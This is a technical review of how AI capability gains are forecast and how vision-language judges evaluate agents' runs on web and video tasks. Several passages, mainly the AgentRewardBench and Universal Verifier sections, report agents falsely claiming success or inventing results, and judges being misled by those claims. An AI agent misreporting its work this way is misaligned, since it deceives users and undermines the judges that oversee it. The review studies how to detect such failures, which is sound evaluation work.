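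*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* models the success rate as roughly exp(−cN^(−α)), the same kind of formula used in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants, so a plot of ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln N should be a straight line. The paper fits the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicts the scores of one with 2.4 billion. Its best result was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the predicted success rate was 5.987% and the actual rate was 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. With a second series of models, the error was about 3% on HumanEval and about 19% on Emoji Movie, where the model guesses a film title from emoji. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one in the fit.

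PassUntil needs a task on which guessing almost never works. A judge that flips a coin gets half its verdicts right, so PassUntil would mostly measure luck. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, improvement also departed from the line, speeding up as the models grew. Hu and colleagues could fit these curves afterwards but did not claim to predict them. They also proved that if every step in a chain follows a line like this, the chain's improvement will not speed up in the same way, because the hardest step ends up limiting the whole chain. Long tasks therefore need not improve suddenly in larger models if their steps improve regularly.

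Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the case where every available model is still at chance. Finetuning, which means further training on examples of the task, made weaker models start to improve, and more examples shifted the starting point further. They described the shift with

E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C,

where E is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants to fit. Extrapolating to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the starting point for models without finetuning.

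They fitted this to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the prediction fell within 0.1 nats of the true point (a nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms). The method could predict that point from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two.

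An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast when models built like Meta's LLaMA 2 would start to solve APPS, a hard programming benchmark. They put the point 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter version, or at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no model to check this forecast against. They also warn that finetuning may reveal less about tasks that combine many skills, as agent tasks do, and judging a hundred-step run combines many skills too. The method is of little use for judges already above chance, because it predicts where improvement starts and not how long it takes to reach 90%.

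### Forecasting once scores are above chance

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got good results with a simple formula:

−ln Q = A / C^α.

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the scores of held-out models that used up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, with a mean relative error of about 2%. Predicting log-likelihood first and then converting it to accuracy gave errors of 6.4% to 6.7%, which the team attributes to errors in the first step carrying over into the second.

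This weakens part of the 2024 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues, who held that shifts among wrong answers do not average out. They mostly measured single questions, and a benchmark's total score can evidently follow a smooth curve even when many of its questions don't. But Krajewski and colleagues worked under favourable conditions. They held the architecture and training recipe fixed and excluded any run within five points of chance from the fit. They also didn't test multimodal models or training after the initial stage, whereas a current vision-language judge is multimodal and has had such further training.

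Developers often need to know only which of two options will turn out better. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, in 14 sizes, on 25 collections of text. In about 80% of pairs of collections, the one that produced higher scores in 150-million-parameter models also did so in 1-billion-parameter models. None of the eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes was more accurate for the same compute.

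At small sizes, the raw probability of the right answer often predicted results better than accuracy did. Using it improved the rankings on two programming benchmarks from nearly useless to about 80% correct, but brought no such improvement on two mathematics benchmarks. Metrics that penalised probability on wrong answers behaved much like accuracy, which fits the finding about ARC. Close to the target size, accuracy became more reliable, so a forecaster who starts with a proxy should expect to switch to accuracy at some point.

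A model that can't yet solve a problem can also be tested on how well it predicts a written solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models expert solutions and recorded how well they predicted each next token, for example whether the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses. Combinations of these measures predicted the ranking of 18 reasoning models on benchmarks left out of the fitting with an average rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

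Patel and colleagues also forecast the final scores of one 7-billion-parameter model from snapshots taken about an eighteenth of the way through its training. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points with their proxy, compared with 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on only five benchmarks, so its lower average error comes mainly from avoiding large misses. Someone could build a similar measure for judges from expert reviews of agent runs, but Patel and colleagues did not test agentic tasks.

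Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on thousands of past accuracy curves instead of fitting a formula. Given the first 20% of a new training run, it predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 points across 66 tasks. Logistic (S-shaped) curves had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss. Their errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones. A single logistic curve fitted to judges from several companies may therefore predict new judges poorly, because each new judge may come from an unfamiliar training recipe.

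### What to put on the horizontal axis

Most of these methods need a model's training compute, its loss or snapshots from partway through training. Outsiders comparing frontier judges have none of these, since developers of closed models generally don't disclose compute.

Disclosure would solve only part of the problem. The usual estimate of compute, 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens), covers the initial training on text. Reinforcement learning adds more compute, much of it used to generate attempts, and there is no reason to expect an operation there to produce the same improvement as one in initial training. Models can also use more compute at run time. Krajewski and colleagues found that the chance of solving a programming problem at least once rose predictably with the number of attempts, without any further training. A judge can likewise write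 longer reasoning, open more screenshots or take a majority vote, so the same trained model can get several different scores.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with a measure of general capability. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying quantities that would account for them. One quantity, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. If S stands for these quantities, their model has two parts:

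- within a family f, S ≈ θ_f·ln C + ν_f, so capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, at a rate that depends on the family;
- across all families, the score on a new task is an S-shaped function of S.

An outsider can skip the first part, because S comes directly from public benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues fitted the second part to weaker models and used it to predict stronger models' scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. These predictions were much better than those based on compute. The formulas they published in May 2024 also stayed accurate for 20 models released later, including one with 405 billion parameters. Wu and Lo object that methods like this usually include some models whose scores have already jumped, which makes the forecast easier.

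The same approach predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from those of weaker models. Of these results, this is the closest to judging, but the test set was only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. Ruan and colleagues had to fit separate curves for chain-of-thought prompting and for voting over several answers, and the benefit of chain of thought grew much more with capability than that of voting. A chart of judges should therefore keep the run-time budget fixed, or at least record it.

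A capability index stops separating models once they all score close to 100% on its benchmarks, and an index built from text exams doesn't measure the ability to read screenshots. Two judges can have the same index score even if one is lenient and the other strict. The index also doesn't show when models will reach a given level, so a forecaster has to predict that first and then predict what a judge at that level will score. Errors in the first prediction carry over into the second.

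Release date avoids that extra step, and it is public for every model. But a trend over time combines the effects of spending, data, training methods and run-time thinking, and extending it assumes that their combined pace will continue. Release date also doesn't distinguish a flagship model from a small, cheap one released the same week. To handle this, forecasters can keep only the scores that beat all earlier ones, though that may leave very few data points.

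Any error in the predicted score shifts the forecast date, and the shift is larger when scores are rising slowly. A 3-point error moves the date by six months if scores are rising by 6 points a year, but by three years if they are rising by only 1 point a year, as may happen near the maximum score.

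## First tests of vision-language models as supervisors, 2023–2024

Almost all the evidence in the dispute over sudden abilities came from text models, but one early experiment scored a vision-language judge on both a pass-or-fail measure and a continuous one. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid robot. CLIP scored each image of the robot by how well it matched a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and training made movements that raised the score more likely, so nobody had to write a formula for kneeling.

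### How CLIP scores a pose

CLIP consists of two networks. One converts an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for text. Training gives matching images and captions vectors that point in similar directions. If s is the vector for the current image and g is the vector for the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

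R = s · g.

Some of what s encodes, such as the look of the background, has nothing to do with the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tried a correction that uses a second, neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", with vector b. The line through b and g captures the change from any robot to a kneeling one. The correction moves s towards its nearest point on that line, proj(s), before comparing it with g:

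R = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖².

The constant α sets how far s moves toward the line. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain cosine, and at α = 1 only the position along the line counts. Most values in between worked better than either extreme, probably because the line leaves out some relevant information. The correction helped small CLIP models most. The main humanoid results did not use it.

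The robot attempted eight poses. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps. It succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It managed hands on hips in 64% of attempts, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. The robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. Hands on hips and crossed arms both look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish them from it.

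The simulator's appearance affected the results. With no change to CLIP, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts with the original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the camera angle was also improved. A trend in judges' scores could therefore partly reflect changes in how researchers present the runs.

### Sudden on one measure, gradual on the other

The researchers then used four CLIP models of different sizes to train the robot to kneel. The robot's success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest.

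They also compared each model's rewards directly with human labels, without training a robot. For a set of images that people had labelled 1 (kneeling) or 0 (not kneeling), they calculated the correlation ρ between reward and label and converted it to a measure called EPIC distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards track the labels perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exactly reversed. It fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. However, the success rate of the robot trained to kneel with these rewards jumped suddenly. Rocamonde and colleagues called the jump a "sharp phase transition" and wrote that it is difficult to predict exactly when the robot will learn the task.

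The training method probably explains much of the jump. Suppose CLIP gives kneeling a score of 0.30 and squatting 0.31 (invented figures). A robot trained to kneel by maximising this score will squat in every attempt and never succeed. If a slightly better model gives kneeling 0.32, the robot will kneel in every attempt, although the rewards have barely changed. Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in the same way.

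The evidence is thin, covering one pose and four models with two training runs each. The smallest model also came from a different developer and was trained on different data, so the four do not form a controlled series. Even with a smooth distance curve, a forecaster in 2023 would have needed to know how small the distance must be before a robot learns to kneel, and nobody knew that until a model had succeeded.

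CLIP scored one image at a time. One image is enough to judge a pose, but not a task such as booking a flight, where judging success requires knowing what happened earlier.

### Testing sequences with ViSTa

David Lindner, one of the researchers on the humanoid experiment, later worked on a test for such tasks, the *ViSTa Dataset* (2024). Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues collected more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. Over 3,000 show a virtual home, more than 900 show the real world and 53 show the video game Minecraft. Each video's level, from 1 to 8, is the number of actions in it. Level 1 videos show a single action, such as opening a door. Some of these actions are fairly complicated. Heating an apple, for example, counts as one action, but the agent has to put the apple in a microwave, turn the microwave on, wait and take the apple out.

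The videos come in small groups called problem sets. The judge scores every video in a set against every description and picks the highest-scoring description for each video. In one set, the first video shows someone putting a fork in a sink, turning on the water and picking the fork up. The second shows them picking up the fork, putting it back and then turning on the water. The two videos contain the same objects and differ only in the order of the actions.

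Wybitul and colleagues reported macro F1, which is the average F1 score over all descriptions. The F1 score for each description is 2PR/(P + R), where P and R are the judge's precision and recall in picking that description. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.17 on a set of three videos with different descriptions and 0.02 on a set of nine.

The tests covered three models. CLIP received 32 frames per video, and the researchers averaged the resulting image vectors. ViCLIP, a smaller relative of CLIP that accepts video, received 8 frames. GPT-4o received 16 frames, described them, wrote a summary and then scored the summary against each description.

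| What the set tests | Example of the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Picking up an apple or a hammer | All three models did well |
| Properties | An open or a closed drawer | CLIP and ViCLIP did worse than on objects |
| Actions | Heating a banana, or leaving it in a microwave that is off | CLIP and ViCLIP did poorly, and GPT-4o struggled with complex actions such as heating |
| General sequences, levels 2–8 | Some of the actions differ | CLIP and GPT-4o kept their scores up to level 8 |
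| Order only, levels 2–8 | Same actions in a different order | CLIP and ViCLIP barely beat the baseline, and GPT-4o fell after level 4 to about half its original score at level 8 |

The halving probably understates GPT-4o's decline, because guessing alone earns some points. If a score falls from 80 to 40 on a test where guessing earns 20, the part above guessing falls from 60 to 20, a drop of two thirds.

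### Progress in the wrong skill

CLIP's results show why the general sequences were a poor test of sequence understanding. This version of CLIP averaged 32 frame vectors, and the average is the same whatever the order of the frames, so it could not detect order. Yet its score on general sequences held steady as they grew from two actions to eight. Videos in those sets usually differ in what they show, so a judge can often match them correctly just by recognising objects, such as a banana in one and a fork in another.

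If a judge can pass a benchmark from single frames, the trend in its scores is weak evidence of whether it can follow events. A forecaster who charted only the general sequences would have concluded that these judges had no difficulty with longer tasks. Newer models would probably also have scored higher as they got better at recognising objects, which would have looked like progress in supervising long tasks.

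The same problem affects more recent benchmarks. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests video reward models, which score the quality of videos, partly by shuffling a video's frames. Nine models' rankings on this test correlated only weakly with their rankings on five established benchmarks (−0.15 to +0.37). None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with nine models a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to reach significance. The benchmark rankings could therefore be weakly related to how well models detect changes in frame order, but they are a poor basis for choosing a judge that has to detect such changes.

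ViSTa has its own limits. Sixteen frames spread over eight actions leave about two frames per action, so GPT-4o may have missed some actions because no frame showed them. Each order-only set contained just two or three videos. The longer virtual-home videos join clips from different recordings, which causes small visual jumps. ViSTa's task of matching a video to one of a few descriptions is also easier than deciding, without alternatives to compare, whether an agent did what it was asked.

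### Order tests in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published ViSTa scores for newer models, so the evidence on later progress comes from similar tests. The closest is VECTOR, which Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *What Happens When*. They joined clips of human actions into one video and asked models to list the actions in order, choosing from 20 categories. The clips are unrelated, so no order is more plausible than another.

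| | Actions named, in any order | Actions in the right position | Whole list right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 4 actions | 94.5% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o, 8 actions | 92.4% | 87.0% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 4 actions | 90.3% | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8 actions | 87.8% | 81.4% | 59.3% |
| People, 4 actions | 95.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| People, 8 actions | 96.9% | 96.3% | 80.0% |

GPT-4o recognised almost as many actions in the longer videos, but it got the whole list right far less often. Much of that drop is expected because a longer list gives more chances for error, as in the exact-match calculations of Schaeffer and colleagues. If Gemini gets four actions right 78% of the time and handles each half of an eight-action video equally well, it should get all eight right about 61% of the time (0.78²), close to its actual score of 59.3%. The same calculation predicts 64% for GPT-4o,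 but it scored 51.7%, so the extra chances for error explain only part of its drop. Both models did much worse again with 16 actions, and beyond a certain point extra frames did not help.

Ahn and colleagues also tested what happens when the true order is unusual. GPT-4o correctly ordered the steps of a campfire video as arranging the stones, lighting the pine needles and observing the ashes. When the researchers swapped the first and last steps in the video, GPT-4o gave the same answer. On one collection of such videos, it got 40.8% of the original orders exactly right but only 2.1% of the shuffled ones. When a model was right about the original video and wrong about the shuffled version, it had repeated its original answer in 78% to 93% of cases, across two collections and three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

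An agent that skips or reorders steps leaves this kind of record, and a judge that assumes the usual steps happened in the usual order would miss the mistake.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) found related failures in 12 models. Some models answered questions about the order of steps in cooking videos even when every frame was black. In another test, the prompt attributed a false claim about the video to a supposed video expert, and sometimes the claim swapped two events. All but one model did worse than a coin flip at rejecting such claims. An agent's confident final message could plausibly mislead a judge similarly.

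*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for models to score well by taking shortcuts. It contains 600 pairs of short videos that show the same things and differ only in timing, such as a person shaking a cup and a person holding it still. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers flip between the videos, and a model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. Guessing would score 6.3%, and people scored 98.2%.

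Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2%, GPT-5 46.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 13.6%. On plain accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%, the same models scored 76.2%, 77.3% and 59.2%, so the order of the top two depends on the metric. Many of the questions are about speed or force, which a judge of screenshots rarely needs to assess, so the low scores are weak evidence about how well these models judge computer tasks.

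*GameplayQA* (2026) is closer to agent supervision, since its questions are about recordings of players in 3D virtual worlds. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71.3% correctly, compared with 80.5% for people. Average accuracy across all the models was 61.2% on basic perception, 56.0% on questions about time, and 38.8% on ordering events across several recordings.

### Where current models stand

The models in those tests are now at least a generation old. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer ones on 579 episodes from real videos. Each question gave the model four or six frames and asked which of two actions came first. The frames do not always settle this. In one example, the first frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, the last show the lamp on and the notebook open, and nothing in between shows which changed first. The right answer is then "unclear", which the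 prompt always offers as an option. The benchmark used four selections of frames per episode and asked each question twice, with the answer letters swapped.

| Model | Right when the frames settle the order | "Unclear" when they do not | All eight answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 96.9% | 81.3% |
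| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% | 67.5% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% | 19.3% |

The best models can now order two visible actions almost perfectly. MiniCPM-V4.7, a small open model, would rank above Gemini 3.8 Flash on a test that forced a choice. But when the frames are insufficient to determine the order, MiniCPM-V4.7 correctly answers "unclear" only about a fifth of the time. A judge that sees only a few screenshots from a long run will often have too few frames to tell.

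The guesses were right more often than chance because the frames contained hints, so a forced-choice test would have counted some of the guesses as understanding.

Letting a model reason before it answered helped a great deal, raising Qwen3.8-27B's share of episodes with all eight answers right from 33.0% to 67.5%. But reasoning also produced a new kind of error. When the first frame already showed the result of one action, the open models that reasoned often inferred that this action had come first. That inference was unsound because the question covered only the recorded segment, and the action might have happened before the segment began.

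A test with two actions in a handful of frames is far shorter than a long agent run. As a rough illustration, confirming the order of eight actions takes seven comparisons between neighbours. If a model gets each comparison right 97.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all seven right about 85% of the time. For a hundred actions, it would get all 99 right only about 10% of the time. A judge rarely needs to verify every pair, and errors may cluster, so accuracy over a whole run could be much higher. Measuring it would require testing current models on long sequences.

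### Judging one claim at a time

In most of these tests, the model can compare possible orders of events, whereas a judge usually has one run and one claim that it succeeded. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the difference with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. It was right 64% of the time when asked which of two events came first, and 62% when choosing between two claims with opposite orders. When it scored each claim separately, it distinguished right from wrong orders only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. It distinguished right events from wrong ones more than 90% of the time in all three formats.

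Part of the trouble is that some videos get high scores for almost any claim. Choi and colleagues split each pair of scores into a midpoint b, shared by the correct and the reordered claim, and a gap δ between them:

score of the correct claim = b + δ/2, and score of the reordered claim = b − δ/2.

Across videos, the midpoint between the scores of the correct and reordered claims varied about twice as much as the gap between them, so a reordered claim about one video could easily outscore a correct claim about another. Choi and colleagues measured this as the chance that a correct claim outscores a reordered one when both are chosen at random. On a test with three-event claims, removing the midpoint raised that chance from 0.54 to 0.69.

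ViSTa's scoring removes this midpoint automatically because it converts each video's scores into shares that add up to 1, and adding the same amount to every description's score leaves the shares unchanged. That makes it a fair test of whether a model detects order, but it probably overstates how well the same model would judge success using a fixed threshold.

The model's internal activity contained at least some information about order, since simple classifiers trained on it separated correct from reordered claims better than the model's own scores did. Choi and colleagues then had the model describe segments of a video in their known order, swapped some of the descriptions to make false claims, and trained it to score the true version higher. This improved its judgement of single claims, and the method also worked on other video models. The gap may be smaller in larger models, but the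 study covered only open models of modest size.

Changing the environment or the scoring method can also help. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must reach a triangle and then a circle, while a vision-language model scores its progress from shuffled frames. A frame near the circle looks the same whether or not the agent has already visited the triangle, and the scores correlated with true progress at only 0.54. When the environment coloured visited shapes yellow, the correlation rose to 0.88. Finding the moment when the agent reached the triangle, and scoring the frames before and after it separately, raised the correlation to 0.99.

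Records of computer use usually provide this kind of memory already, because they list the agent's actions in order alongside the screenshots. A judge therefore has less need to work out the sequence from images alone, but it still has to check whether each action had the effect the agent reported.

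## Judges of web agents: AgentRewardBench and the Universal Verifier

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad test of judges on web tasks. It contains 1,302 runs in which one of four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5-VL) operated a web browser. The tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping, posting on forums and updating schedules in office software. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the runs and recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could cause side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

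### Twelve judges, none above 70% precision

Lù and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with those of twelve judges. Most of the judges used the same prompt with different models. These models received the agent's actions and written reasoning, and the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers).

The best judge was GPT-4o with the text outline. It accepted 83.1% of the successful runs, but its precision was 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. People were more consistent: when a second annotator reviewed the runs with GPT-4o as the agent on one of the five benchmarks, they agreed with the first annotator on 89.3% of them.

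Many of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

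More evidence did not always help. GPT-4o mini reached 64.5% precision with the screenshot alone and 62.1% with the screenshot and the outline together.

The benchmarks' own checking programs had a precision of 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The program accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Errors like this changed the ranking of agents. On the WebArena benchmark, the programs ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the annotators ranked GPT-4o well ahead.

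The judges were nearly useless at detecting side effects. The published percentages imply that 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) had side effects. GPT-4o caught 66 of these but flagged about 860 runs in total, so its precision was 7.7%, compared with 6.5% for a judge that flagged every run.

### How good is 70% precision?

The best judge did better on outcomes than its precision suggests, because precision depends on the share of runs that succeeded. In the test portion, about 295 runs succeeded and 811 failed. The best judge wrongly accepted about 106 of the failures. It therefore rejected 87% of them (its failure recall), and its overall accuracy was 86%. On these runs, a judge that accepted 90% of successes and rejected 90% of failures would have a precision of only 77%.

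However, many of the failures were easy to recognise. Rosset and colleagues found that the agent ran out of allowed steps in 707 of the 1,302 runs, and 94% of those runs had failed. A rule that accepts every run the agent ended by itself, without examining what the agent did, would accept 88% of the successes and reject 70% of the failures, for a d′ of about 1.7. The best judge's d′ was only moderately higher, at about 2.1.

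### WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge

*WebVoyager* (2024) introduced a web agent, a set of tasks on live websites, and one of the earliest judges for web agents. The judge, GPT-4V, received the task, the agent's final answer and the last several screenshots, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Rosset and colleagues describe a version in which the judge gets every screenshot, up to a limit of 30, but not the list of actions. On 300 of the original tasks, the judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, which matched the agreement between the human annotators.

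WebVoyager's judge did much worse on harder tasks. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) collected 300 tasks on 136 live websites and had people review six agents' attempts. The judge, now using GPT-4o, agreed with the reviewers only 73.9% of the time. Xue and colleagues mainly blamed the agents' final answers, which often contained false claims that the judge accepted. WebVoyager's own tasks had also been fairly easy. A simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of the new tasks.

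A judge can therefore match people on one set of runs and fall well short of them on the next without having changed much.

Xue and colleagues proposed WebJudge as a replacement. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and only screenshots above a threshold go forward.
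3. It gives a verdict based on the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge does not read the agent's final answer, so a false claim there cannot affect its verdict. However, it can miss errors when an agent finds the right information but reports it wrongly. WebJudge agreed with the reviewers 83.6% of the time with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini, a small reasoning model. With o4-mini, it was least accurate on the two strongest agents, Claude Computer Use 3.7 (82.3%) and OpenAI's Operator (83.7%). Operator's runs often had more than 100 screenshots.

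### Later scores on AgentRewardBench

WebJudge's precision on AgentRewardBench was 82.0%, compared with 69.8% reported in the same month, but this is not an overall improvement once recall is included. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists both WebJudge's precision and its recall. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming 295 successes and 811 failures.

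| Judge | Precision | Success recall | Failure recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 83.8% | 55.9% | 96% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o with text outline (April 2025) | 69.8% | 83.1% | 87% | 2.1 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini (April 2025) | 82.0% | 47.8% | 96% | 1.7 |
| SeekJudge-9B (July 2026) | 74.2% | 79.2% | 90% | 2.1 |

WebJudge was stricter than the GPT-4o judge but worse at telling success from failure. SeekJudge-9B, which Wan and colleagues trained as a judge, has almost the same d′ as the best judge of fifteen months earlier, though it is much smaller. A forecaster who plotted precision would see rapid progress in the first month and then a decline, even though d′ hardly changed.

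*GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published precision, 89.2%. Its judge divides the list of actions into sub-tasks, examines the screenshots for each sub-task separately, and then weighs the results to reach a final verdict. With o4-mini it reached 86.7%, so most of its lead over WebJudge does not come from a newer model. Zhai and colleagues did not publish its recall on these runs. If GUIDE accepts the same share of successes as WebJudge did, its d′ is about 2.0. It would need to accept about 77% of successes to reach a d′ of 2.56, the level at which a judge can achieve 90% recall on both successes and failures.

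GUIDE did reach 90% on both measures on another set, 932 runs from an e-commerce platform, where it accepted 93.6% of the successes and rejected about 97% of the failures. These runs averaged about 19 steps, and none had more than 80. In the longest group, with 50 to 80 steps, GUIDE's accuracy was 93.2% and WebJudge's was 75.0%. Only 18.2% of those runs succeeded, so rejecting all of them would have scored 81.8%, and the group may have contained as few as 44 runs. The result is still good evidence that dividing up a run helps in judging long runs, because WebJudge did nearly as well as GUIDE on runs of 10 to 20 steps.

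### Inside the Universal Verifier

The Universal Verifier is the judge that Rosset and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, built for web tasks. It makes many separate calls to a model:

1. The model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, from the user's goal alone. It has not seen the run, so it can't adjust the criteria to fit what the agent did.
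2. It scores the rubric using only the agent's text.
3. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion, and the system keeps the best few for each criterion.
4. It extracts the evidence in those screenshots and drops any criterion that turned out not to apply, such as reporting a seat price when no flights were available.
5. It scores the rubric again, this time with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. A gap between the two scores can expose an invented result.
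6. It looks for anything the agent did that the user had not asked for.
7. It decides whether the user's goal was achieved, separately from the process score that the rubric gives.

A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, but the system can catch small errors. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, when the page the agent had read gave 2.8%.

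Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in kappa during development to better rubrics. Early rubrics often included things nobody had requested. For a task about finding a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers, an early rubric required ticket details and links, so the agent earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. The improved rubric left these out, and the agent passed with 5 out of 6.

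Another change stopped rubrics from deducting points several times for the same mistake. In one task, an agent had to find the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and look up that member's net worth, but it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The new rubric deducts points for the wrong choice but not for the competent search that followed, though the outcome still counts as a failure.

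### Results on CUAVerifierBench

To test the system, the researchers built CUAVerifierBench from runs by Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent from Microsoft. In-house annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106 on tasks that Xue and colleagues collected. The table gives the results for outcomes, including those for versions of the two older judges that use GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier's model.

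| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 runs | Success / failure recall | Kappa, 106 runs | Success / failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 76% / 55% | 0.13 | 88% / 40% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 56% / 90% | 0.36 | 82% / 72% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 67% / 78% | 0.26 | 88% / 60% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 43% / 93% | 0.31 | 71% / 74% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 68% / 99% | 0.58 | 69% / 92% |

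The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa on both sets, and its false positive rates are only 1% and 8%, but it rejects nearly a third of the runs that succeeded. That may be acceptable for choosing training examples, where a bad example can do more harm than a missing one, but it would make the verifier a poor way to measure an agent's success rate.

These percentages come from very few runs. The rates imply that about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded, so the judge rejected about five successes (31%). The true share could plausibly be between 13% and 53%. On the first set, about 59 runs failed, and a 1% false positive rate means the judge accepted fewer than one of them on average. Its d′ there is about 2.8, enough to reach 90% on both recalls with a suitable threshold. If it had accepted three failed runs, d′ would have been about 2.1, which is too low for that.

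### Annotators who had seen the verdict

The outside annotators labelled each run twice. They first judged it when they could see the Universal Verifier's unscored rubric but not its verdict. Then they read the verdict and the scores and said whether they agreed. The kappa of 0.58 is based on the second set of labels.

Kappa was only 0.39 against the annotators' first set of labels, and the judge rejected 62% of the runs they had labelled successful. A rough reconstruction from the published rates suggests that the judge accepted about 15 runs, while the annotators counted about 29 successes at first and about 17 after reading the judge's reasoning. Most of the improvement in agreement therefore came from annotators changing their labels to match the judge.

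The annotators often had good reason to change their judgements. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure, and one annotator described several errors that the judge had caught. In one case, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. It set all the filters correctly but chose a car that was not the cheapest on the page. The annotator had trusted the agent's careful process and missed that the answer was wrong.

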